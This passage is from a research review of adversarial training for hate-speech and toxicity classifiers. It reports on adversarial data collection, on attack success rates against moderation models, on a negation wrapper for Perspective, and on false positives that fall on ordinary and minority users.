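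Chance could also have contributed to the loss on swapped letters. The figures for these groups, which have about 140 to 210 cases each, all correspond to whole numbers of cases. Averages over several training runs rarely would, which suggests that the figures come from a single run. The loss is about 20 cases, and another random seed might give a different number. The gains on neutral and positive mentions, at 82 and 111 cases, are much less likely to be due to chance.

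### From adversarial questions to ordinary ones

The best evidence on whether adversarial examples help with ordinary hard text comes from other language tasks. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, 2021) ran a randomized experiment with a single round of data collection. They randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or questions with no model to fool. Workers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and marked the answers in the text. All three groups saw the same passages and got the same basic pay, with a bonus for each question that fooled a model.

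Kaushik and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how the questions were obtained. For example, if two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, the first set included those two. The second set included two random questions from the same adversarial group, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and the third included two questions from the workers who wrote without a model. Each set had about 11,300 questions. This design separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that succeeded.

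The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the marked ones, first for BERT and then for RoBERTa.

| Training questions | Test: questions that fooled BERT | Test: new ordinary questions | Test: an earlier ordinary dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 34.4 / 49.2 | 47.5 / 67.9 | 34.5 / 41.4 |
| Random, from people trying to fool BERT | 37.7 / 48.0 | 62.4 / 72.5 | 46.4 / 50.6 |
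| From people with no model to beat | 33.6 / 42.9 | 68.6 / 74.4 | 48.6 / 51.0 |

Models did better when trained on the same kind of question they were tested on, whether adversarial or ordinary, and this usually held on data from elsewhere. On three adversarial test sets from an earlier project, RoBERTa scored 6 to 9 points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. On 12 outside datasets, which included trivia, biomedical and textbook questions, models trained on adversarial data usually did worse than those trained on ordinary questions.

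Keeping only the successful questions was particularly harmful for BERT. It scored 15 points lower on new ordinary questions than after training on a random selection from the same writers, and it did no better on questions that fool BERT. The questions a model gets wrong are probably an unusual sample of what people ask, so a model trained only on them learns little about the rest.

The results also varied between models, and ELECTRA gained nothing on the outside adversarial tests from training on questions written to fool it. Hate speech projects usually add adversarial texts to existing data instead of training on them alone. Kaushik and colleagues also tested this approach by combining the new questions with the original 23,100. This restored performance on the original dataset, whichever new questions they used. But on the new ordinary questions, BERT scored only 52.6 when trained with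 the fooling questions added, compared with 69.0 when trained with ordinary ones added.

### Twenty rounds of collection

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round of adversarial data collection was too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, they suggested that annotators might concentrate on a model's most obvious weakness at first and cover a wide range of difficulties only after many rounds of retraining. To make many rounds practical, they limited the task to ten paragraphs from old books. Crowdworkers wrote statements, and RoBERTa predicted whether each one followed from its paragraph.

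One group of workers wrote statements without a model. A second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group produced 550 statements per round for 20 rounds, and other workers checked the labels. The final test consisted of about 980 statements that researchers wrote about the same paragraphs. They tried to make these difficult but had no model to fool, so the test is a reasonable example of ordinary hard text.

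After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was the most accurate. Its progress then slowed, while the models trained on adversarial statements continued to improve. After 20 rounds, the model trained against a regularly updated opponent reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, whose accuracy was therefore about 79%. The model trained against an unchanging opponent scored between these two, so part of the benefit came from retraining the opponent between rounds.

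The adversarial statements were longer, used more varied wording, and contained fewer accidental clues to the label. A classifier that saw the statement without the paragraph guessed the label correctly 75% of the time for ordinary statements and 70% for adversarial ones. A model can't learn to rely on such clues if the training data contain few of them.

Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged a few adversarial statements to be better value than many ordinary ones. The benefit was smaller for ALBERT, which was not the model the workers had tried to fool. ALBERT reached 85.8% accuracy with the dynamic adversarial data and 83.1% with the ordinary data, so it made about 16% fewer errors with the adversarial data.

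The benefit did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two outside datasets, all three kinds of training gave about the same accuracy as the starting model, which had seen none of the new statements. After twenty rounds, adversarial training did help with examples that nobody had written to fool a model, which removed one limitation that Kaushik and colleagues had found. But it helped only with paragraphs for which the model already had about 700 training examples.

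### What carries over to hate speech

These experiments give good reason to doubt that a classifier that improves on adversarial hate speech also improves on ordinary posts. They are consistent with Dinan and colleagues' finding that first-round adversarial messages prepared a classifier for third-round ones better than ordinary messages did, because both rounds were adversarial. They also suggest keeping annotator-written texts that failed to fool the classifier, as Vidgen and colleagues did.

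The experiment by Wallace and colleagues doesn't show that three or four rounds are too few for hate speech. Each of its rounds had 550 statements about ten paragraphs, while Vidgen and colleagues collected about 10,000 entries per round on a much wider range of subjects. For hate speech, adversarial data could overtake ordinary data after fewer rounds or more, or not at all.

Performance on adversarial tests also matters more in hate speech detection than in question answering. Few people asking a question want the system to misunderstand it, so Kaushik and colleagues could reasonably treat the ordinary datasets as the more important test. But moderation systems face people trying to evade them as well as ordinary users, so a gain limited to adversarial text is still useful, provided that annotators' tricks resemble those of real evaders.

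Tests on outside data are also harder to interpret for hate speech. Kaushik and colleagues point out that no classifier can be robust to every change in its data without further assumptions. Researchers commonly assume, often without saying so, that the texts may change but the rule for labelling them does not:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x)\neq p_{\text{test}}(x),\qquad p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)$$

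The second half often fails here because datasets define hate speech differently. GAHD, for example, counts only marginalized groups as protected, and includes poor people among them. If a classifier learned this rule perfectly, some of its answers would be counted as errors on a dataset that also protects majority groups, so its score would fall even if it interpreted the new texts as well as the old ones.

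*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. It repeated and extended a 2025 comparison of hate speech detectors, and included the classifier from Vidgen and colleagues' four rounds. On unaltered machine-written texts about 34 identity groups, the classifier's F1 was 0.818, fifth among nine detectors whose scores ranged from 0.722 to 0.844. On a collection of human-written posts, where every detector did much worse, its F1 was 0.549, fifth of eight.

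A classifier trained on four rounds of adversarial text performed neither unusually well nor unusually badly on text not written to fool it. The detectors differ in their underlying models and other training data, so their ranking doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial examples.

### Newer detectors under attack

Becker and colleagues also attacked three detectors: Perspective, an open-source classifier called TweetHate, and OpenAI's newer moderation model. They used six attacks that alter letters, words or whole sentences, and three sets of 120 hateful machine-written texts. The table gives the success rates of the weakest and strongest attacks.

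| Detector | Texts used in 2025 | New sample from the same collection | Newly generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 77–97% | 72–88% | 79–92% |
| OpenAI's newer model | 71–99% | 67–92% | 76–97% |
| TweetHate | 77–98% | 67–99% | 66–98% |

Even the weakest attack got past each detector at least about two thirds of the time. The lower figures for the second sample show how much these results depend on the choice of texts. The 2025 study selected its texts using a lower threshold for OpenAI's older model than it later used to judge the attacks, so some texts were borderline from the start.

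Becker and colleagues put the newer OpenAI model's average improvement over its predecessor at about 5 points. That figure averages the absolute changes, even though one attack became slightly more successful. Counting that attack as a loss lowers the average improvement to about 4 points. They tested a version from September 2024, so the result doesn't cover moderation systems released since then.

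The improvement against one attack was larger than the average. A version of this attack that left the names of identity groups unchanged succeeded 95.5% of the time against the older model and 82.5% against the newer one. The unrestricted version succeeded 99.1% of the time against the newer model, but it often changed the group's name. Becker and colleagues suggest that some of those altered texts no longer expressed hatred of a protected group, in which case the detector classified them correctly.

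They read samples of ten altered texts to check how many of the successful attacks had left the text hateful. For the weakest attack on OpenAI's newer model, eight of the ten were still as hateful as the originals. If that share is typical, this attack got more than half of the hateful texts past the detector with their meaning intact, though ten texts are too few for a precise estimate.

Attacks that altered the text without querying the target detector were much less successful, working between 17% and 64% of the time, depending on the detector and the texts. The attacks that Furniturewala and Zubiaga transferred to Llama Guard 2 had an even lower overall success rate. This is reassuring about people who can't test their posts against a filter, but it is another reason to distrust fixed adversarial tests.

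Becker and colleagues did not attack the classifier from Vidgen and colleagues' four rounds, so their study can't show whether training on adversarial texts written by people would have lowered these success rates.

### Handling negation outside the classifier

Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, tried to correct Perspective's false alarms on phrases like "not an idiot" without changing the classifier. Their program splits a comment into segments that a "not" applies to and segments that it doesn't, and asks Perspective to score each one. If a negated segment scores above 0.5, the program subtracts its score from 1. It then averages the results, weighted by the number of words in each segment:

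$$T=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\,t_i$$

Here *nᵢ* is the number of words in segment *i*, *n* is the number in the whole comment, and *tᵢ* is the segment's score after any reversal. In a comment about climate change that ends "If you think differently you are not an idiot", Perspective gives "not an idiot" a score of 0.932, which the reversal changes to 0.068. The other segments all score 0.12 or less. The comment's total falls from 0.80 to about 0.1.

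Alexiou and Mertoguno tested the method on 800 Jigsaw comments in which a program had inserted "not" before toxic words, counting "non-toxic" as the correct label. Perspective labeled 0.3% of the comments correctly without the method, and between 82% and 87% with the two best versions of it.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test contains no comments that the method should flag. A program that called everything harmless would score 100%. Averaging by length alone lowers scores, since harmless words dilute a short insult. In the climate example, it reduced the score to 0.20. On the 800 comments, reversal without averaging was right only 58% to 59% of the time. Some of the comments also contained other toxic words without a "not", so "non-toxic" may not always have been the right answer.

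The method needs only the scores, so it can work with a closed service. Alexiou and Mertoguno argue that adversarial training is impractical for negation because every phrase has too many variations. The GAHD results cast doubt on this. Training on GAHD raised accuracy on HateCheck's negated hateful statements, which are harmless, from 24% to 58%, although the classifier had not trained on HateCheck's sentences.

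It also raised accuracy on hate expressed by negating something positive, as in "they don't deserve respect", from 83% to 94%. A classifier that had learned to treat "not" as a sign of harmlessness would have become worse at these. That seems to have happened when Goldzycher and colleagues added only 800 contrastive edits. Accuracy on harmless negated statements rose to 79%, but accuracy on the hateful ones fell to 48%. The rule for reversing scores can't help with these hateful statements because it applies only when the negated words are toxic.

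Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but closes at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Anyone who wants to keep using the negation method will need to run it on a different classifier. Alexiou and Mertoguno tried two they had trained themselves, but both missed several of nine plainly toxic sentences that Perspective caught.

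Perspective's closure also affects research on robustness. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) discuss what it means for fields that have relied on the service for measurement. Becker and colleagues already could not tell whether Google had changed the model behind Perspective since the 2025 study. From January, nobody outside Google will be able to attack the model again, so later researchers will be unable to check the published success rates.

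## The cost on ordinary text

Most people who post online aren't trying to get past a filter, so a classifier mainly handles undisguised text. Training on perturbed or adversarial text often makes it slightly worse at classifying these ordinary posts, usually because it flags more harmless ones, though some classifiers got no worse.

### Scores before and after

Most of the scores below come from experiments described in earlier sections. The rest come from *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), in which Turbal, Mazur and colleagues trained several models on a collection where half of the texts are hate speech. They trained each model once in the usual way and once with adversarial examples as 10% of the training data.

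| Training | Test text | Metric | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and distractors (Kurita and colleagues) | Jigsaw comments | F1, toxic class | 0.685 → 0.653 |
| The same | OffensEval tweets | F1, offensive class | 0.730 → 0.685 |
| One attack program (Bespalov and colleagues) | Davidson tweets | Macro F1, three classes | 0.730 → 0.738 |
| Five attack programs | Davidson tweets | Macro F1, three classes | 0.730 → 0.685 |
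| One attack program | Jigsaw comments, toxic or not | Macro F1, two classes | 0.823 → 0.823 |
| Three rounds of adversarial messages (Dinan and colleagues) | Wikipedia comments | F1, offensive class | 0.834 → 0.780 |
| As many ordinary messages | Wikipedia comments | F1, offensive class | 0.834 → 0.821 |
| Four rounds of GAHD (Goldzycher and colleagues) | German posts and comments | Macro F1 | Slight fall |
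| Three rounds of emoji texts (Kirk and colleagues) | Earlier adversarial texts, mostly without emoji | F1, hateful class | 0.847 → 0.844 |
| 10% adversarial examples (Turbal and colleagues) | Balanced hate speech collection | Accuracy | 78.1% → 75.8% |

The metrics differ too much to rank the losses. When toxic text is rare, extra false positives sharply reduce F1 on the toxic class. They reduce macro F1 less because it also includes the harmless class, where scores are usually high. Accuracy on a balanced dataset gives missed insults and false alarms equal weight.

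Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier on three rounds of adversarial messages. Its recall on Wikipedia comments rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. These figures imply about two and a half times as many false positives as before, whereas training on the same number of ordinary messages increased false positives by only about a quarter. The F1 of Kurita and colleagues' BERT on Jigsaw also fell, mainly because false positives rose by roughly 15%.

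Adversarial training can improve a classifier on some ordinary text. On offensive messages that crowdworkers wrote without trying to fool a classifier, three rounds of adversarial training raised F1 from 68.1 to 83.7, because the original classifier had learned only from Wikipedia comments. Training on ordinary messages instead raised it to 88.0. The difference again came from false positives. The adversarially trained classifier flagged 82 of 2,700 harmless small-talk messages, while the one trained on ordinary messages flagged 26.

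The emoji result is weak evidence about ordinary posts, because annotators wrote the test texts to fool earlier classifiers or made them by editing such texts.

The figures from Turbal and colleagues deserve little weight. They ran the experiment with two attack programs, and BERT's accuracy before adversarial training differs between the two by exactly 0.27 points on each of three datasets. In one of the experiments, a larger version of BERT beats the smaller one by exactly 0.75 points on all three. Separate training runs would hardly ever produce such constant gaps. Adversarial training also failed to protect BERT against the attack program used for the table, whose success rate on hate speech rose from 30.6% to 33.9%.

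Furniturewala and Zubiaga's augmented classifiers had larger losses on Jigsaw, 6 to 11 points of accuracy, but none on ToxiGen.

### A million posts

A test set usually contains far more hate speech than a platform does, which makes false positives look less serious than they are. Suppose that a platform receives a million posts and that 1% of them, or 10,000, are hateful. Before retraining, its classifier catches 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Retraining raises both rates, to 85% and 4%. (All these figures are invented, but the classifier that Dinan and colleagues trained changed in a similar way.)

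| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 19,800 | 39,600 |
| Precision | 29% | 18% |

The platform catches 500 more hateful posts and wrongly flags 19,800 more harmless ones, or about 40 for each extra hateful post it catches. If moderators check everything the classifier flags, they have 48,100 posts to read instead of 27,800. If the platform removes flagged posts automatically, more people lose harmless posts they wrote.

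Precision depends on the share of hateful posts, π, as well as on recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

The same two classifiers would therefore look quite different on test sets with other shares of hate speech:

| Share of hateful text | Precision, before → after | F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% → 96% | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| 10% | 82% → 70% | 0.81 → 0.77 |
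| 1% | 29% → 18% | 0.42 → 0.29 |

Retraining looks like a success on a balanced test set, where accuracy rises from 89% to 90.5%. It looks like a modest loss on a test set with 10% hateful text, roughly the share in Jigsaw. On the platform, it nearly doubles the false alarms for each hateful post caught, from about 2.5 to 4.7. Researchers can avoid most of this confusion by reporting recall and the false positive rate separately, since neither depends directly on the share of hateful posts.

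### Possible causes

Researchers have tested few of the possible explanations for the drop in performance on ordinary posts, and none of the tests measured how much of the drop each explanation accounts for.

The best-supported explanation is a change in the share of hateful text. If the training data contain a larger share than before, and the texts within each class stay the same, an ideal classifier multiplies its odds of "hateful" for every post by the same factor:

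$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here π and π′ are the old and new shares, and *p* and *p*′ are the old and new scores. Increasing the share from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25. A harmless post that scored 0.30 now scores 0.49, just below a threshold of 0.5, and one that scored 0.35 now exceeds the threshold.

Goldzycher and colleagues came closest to testing this when they added 800 examples at a time to the same training data. Adding mostly hateful examples increased false alarms on HateCheck, while adding mostly harmless ones reduced false alarms but increased misses. But the two sets also came from different sources, and HateCheck isn't ordinary text. The slight fall on German posts came after they added the second round of GAHD, which is about three quarters hateful. That fits the explanation, although GAHD's definition of hate speech,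 which protects only marginalized groups, may also have conflicted with the labels in the older collections.

A change in the share of offensive messages can't explain much of the loss that Dinan and colleagues measured, because they added nine harmless messages for every offensive one, which is close to the mix in the Wikipedia comments.

Bespalov and colleagues found that their classifier performed worse on ordinary text after training on examples from five attack programs. All five programs altered only toxic tweets, so the share of toxic tweets in the training data rose, which may explain the loss. They attribute it instead to the larger number of adversarial examples, but did not test this. Macro AUC barely changed (0.935 before and 0.932 after), which suggests that the classifier still ranked tweets about as well and had mainly shifted the cutoff between classes.

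It is unclear from the reported averages which tweets the classifier got wrong. Macro recall fell from 0.710 to 0.641. Because this is an average over three classes, a fall of about 21 points in a single class would be enough to explain the drop. In that case, the classifier could have missed about 30 more of the 145 hateful tweets in the test set, perhaps calling them merely offensive, or it could have flagged about 90 more of the roughly 450 harmless tweets, which would be much worse for ordinary users.

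After training on noisy text, BERT became worse at ranking ordinary posts, with its AUC falling from 0.974 to 0.968 on Jigsaw and from 0.889 to 0.875 on OffensEval. Kurita and colleagues suggest that their classifiers overfitted to the noise, learning peculiarities of the altered text that don't help with normal text, but they did not test this. A lack of clean examples could also explain the drop. Kurita and colleagues applied the noise to the training comments themselves and don't mention keeping the originals, so BERT may have seen many insults mostly in disguised form. Training on both versions of each comment would help to separate the two explanations.

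Wrong labels are another plausible cause. Some attacks remove the insult but leave the text labelled "toxic", so a classifier trained on it could learn to flag harmless words. This is an inference, because none of the studies in the table compared scores on ordinary text with and without the mislabelled examples, and the indirect evidence is weak. Training on ToxicTrap alone didn't lower F1, although ToxicTrap can make this kind of error. When Zhu and colleagues filtered out about half of the wrong labels, their classifiers did only slightly better on altered comments.

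There is better evidence that altering only toxic texts teaches a classifier to treat odd wording as a sign of toxicity, since Zhu and colleagues reduced false alarms on altered harmless comments by adding such comments to the training data. The problem could well extend to ordinary posts, because they also contain typos, slang and foreign words, which a tokenizer breaks into similar fragments, but this too is an inference, since the result concerns altered text.

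Altering both classes may not completely stop misspelling from being a clue to toxicity. Kurita and colleagues altered words from their list wherever they appeared, in both toxic and harmless comments. But toxic comments presumably contain more of the listed words, so a heavily misspelled comment was still more likely to be toxic.

HatemojiCheck includes 45 harmless sentences, such as "I hate dogs", in which an emoji replaces a letter. Kirk and colleagues' classifier got 67% of these right before the emoji training and 64% after two rounds of it, a difference of one sentence. Training had included harmless texts with emoji, which may have prevented a larger increase in false alarms. The classifier still flagged about a third of the sentences, perhaps as much because of the word "hate" as because of the spelling.

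The small talk that Dinan and colleagues used as harmless text may have had a similar effect by giving the classifier few examples of harmless negation. Wikipedia editors arguing about an article probably use negation more than people discussing their hobbies do. Training on the ordinary offensive messages, which were also paired with small talk, did much less damage, so small talk alone can't be the cause.

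### A threshold chosen on difficult text

Part of the loss Dinan and colleagues found on ordinary text may come from how they set the threshold. They effectively set it after training, by adjusting each classifier's final bias to get the best F1 on a validation set. For the adversarially trained classifiers, this set contained adversarial messages.

The choice matters because the best threshold for F1 is lower when the task is harder. F1 can be written as

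$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{\text{posts flagged}+\text{posts that are offensive}}$$

where *TP* is the number of offensive posts flagged. Suppose that a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities. Flagging one more post with score *p* adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach.

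The classifier trained on three sets of ordinary messages reached an F1 of 0.88 on tests of ordinary messages, which implies a threshold of 0.44. The one trained on three adversarial rounds reached 0.68 on adversarial tests, which implies 0.34. If both were applied to Wikipedia comments, the second would flag every comment with a score between 0.34 and 0.44, while the first would let those comments through.

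Real classifiers' scores are rarely accurate probabilities, so these numbers only indicate the direction of the effect. Dinan and colleagues don't report AUC, which would help separate the loss due to the threshold from the loss due to poorer ranking. Kurita and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the training data. If that data was noisy, their results on clean comments could have the same problem.

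### What adjustments can recover

The easiest remedy is to reset the threshold using a sample of ordinary posts with a realistic share of hate speech. On the imaginary platform, the operator could raise the threshold until the retrained classifier flagged 2% of harmless posts, as the old one did, and then compare the two classifiers' recall. If the retrained classifier's recall were still above the old one's 80%, retraining would have helped with ordinary text as well, while any shortfall would be the performance lost to retraining.

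If a change multiplies all the odds by the same factor, the classifier still ranks the posts in the same order, so moving the threshold can completely undo the change, but it can't repair a ranking that has become worse. Adjusting the boundaries between the three classes could therefore probably recover most of the loss in Bespalov and colleagues' classifier, while some of the loss in Kurita and colleagues' BERT would remain after moving its threshold.

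Raising the threshold also loses some of the protection gained in training, because disguised insults tend to score lower than plain ones. BERT's AUC figures suggest that training on noise can still be worthwhile. On Jigsaw, it reduced the share of pairs in which a harmless comment outscored a toxic one from 9.9% to 6.0% for noisy comments, but raised it from 2.6% to 3.2% for clean ones. If the comments in each pair were either both noisy or both clean, training on noise would lower the overall share once noisy pairs made up more than about 13% of the total, or about 29% on OffensEval. This calculation is crude because on a real platform disguised insults are mostly ranked against clean harmless posts, but it shows that the benefit depends on how common disguises are.

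Developers can also change the mixing ratio, which is the weight of adversarial texts relative to ordinary ones. Dinan and colleagues tuned this ratio on their new validation data, so the tuning did not favour settings that preserved performance on Wikipedia comments. Kirk and colleagues compared four settings after each round, repeating the new texts 1, 5, 10 or 100 times. They chose the classifier with the highest average of its accuracy on the latest texts and its accuracy on all earlier rounds.

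The best number of repetitions was 100 after the first week, one after the second and five after the third. Their method kept the loss on the earlier texts to 0.3 points of F1. This figure may slightly understate the loss, because they reported scores on the same test sets they used to choose the classifier. They found that the number of repetitions mattered less than the choice of underlying model, so their results don't establish that careful mixing prevented a larger loss.

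Keeping the original data in the training set may not prevent a loss in performance on new ordinary text, and a validation set drawn from that data can fail to show the loss. In Kaushik and colleagues' question-answering experiment, BERT's performance recovered on the original dataset but not on newly written ordinary questions.

Early stopping ends training when the score on a validation set stops improving. It should help if a classifier first learns useful patterns and only later memorizes noise. Kirk and colleagues used it, and Bespalov and colleagues used it for their original classifiers, but neither group compared results with and without it. Early stopping can't help with a mislabelled example that the classifier learns early, or with a threshold chosen on the wrong kind of text.

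The validation set for early stopping needs both ordinary and freshly attacked posts. In Furniturewala and Zubiaga's experiment, the score on ordinary comments did not reveal that robustness had collapsed. A developer who tracks only attacked posts could miss a rise in false alarms.

### Whose posts are wrongly flagged

An average false positive rate can hide errors concentrated on a few groups. Suppose that 2% of the harmless posts on the imaginary platform, or 19,800, mention a minority. If retraining caused the classifier to flag half of them, those 9,900 posts would make up half of the 19,800 additional false positives, and the other 98% of harmless posts would produce the rest. A user who often wrote about being gay or Muslim would lose far more posts than the average user.

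Sentences that mention a minority and posts that oppose hate speech are among the most common false positives in HateCheck. Before training on GAHD, Goldzycher and colleagues' classifier flagged 71% of the German test cases that condemn hate speech by quoting it and 63% of those that condemn it by referring to it without a full quotation. Training on all four rounds of GAHD lowered these rates to 30% and 34%. Adversarial training can therefore protect people who write such text if the data include difficult harmless examples, but it can also harm them. Adding only the mostly hateful translated examples made the classifier flag nearly every neutral or positive mention of a minority, and training on contrastive edits increased false alarms in several of Sen and colleagues' tests.

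All the language models that Goldzycher and colleagues tested in 2024 misclassified the same 30 GAHD examples, both with and without sample answers in the prompt. All 30 were harmless, and many were replies to hate speech or reports of hate crimes.

In Kirk and colleagues' emoji tests, classifiers flagged even affectionate sentences as hateful. When a friendly emoji replaced a threatening verb aimed at a group, Perspective classified only 20% of the sentences correctly, and the classifier trained on the earlier text-only rounds got 42% right. After emoji training, the figure was between 73% and 77%. The final classifier's error rates also varied less across the six groups in the tests than Perspective's, which differed most noticeably for women and disabled people.

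These test cases come from templates with similar numbers of sentences for each group, so they don't measure how many real users a classifier would affect. The studies in the table also don't report false positives on ordinary posts by the writer's dialect or first language. If a classifier has learned to treat unusual spelling as a sign of hate speech, people who write in a dialect or a second language may be especially likely to have harmless posts flagged, and this would barely change the average scores.
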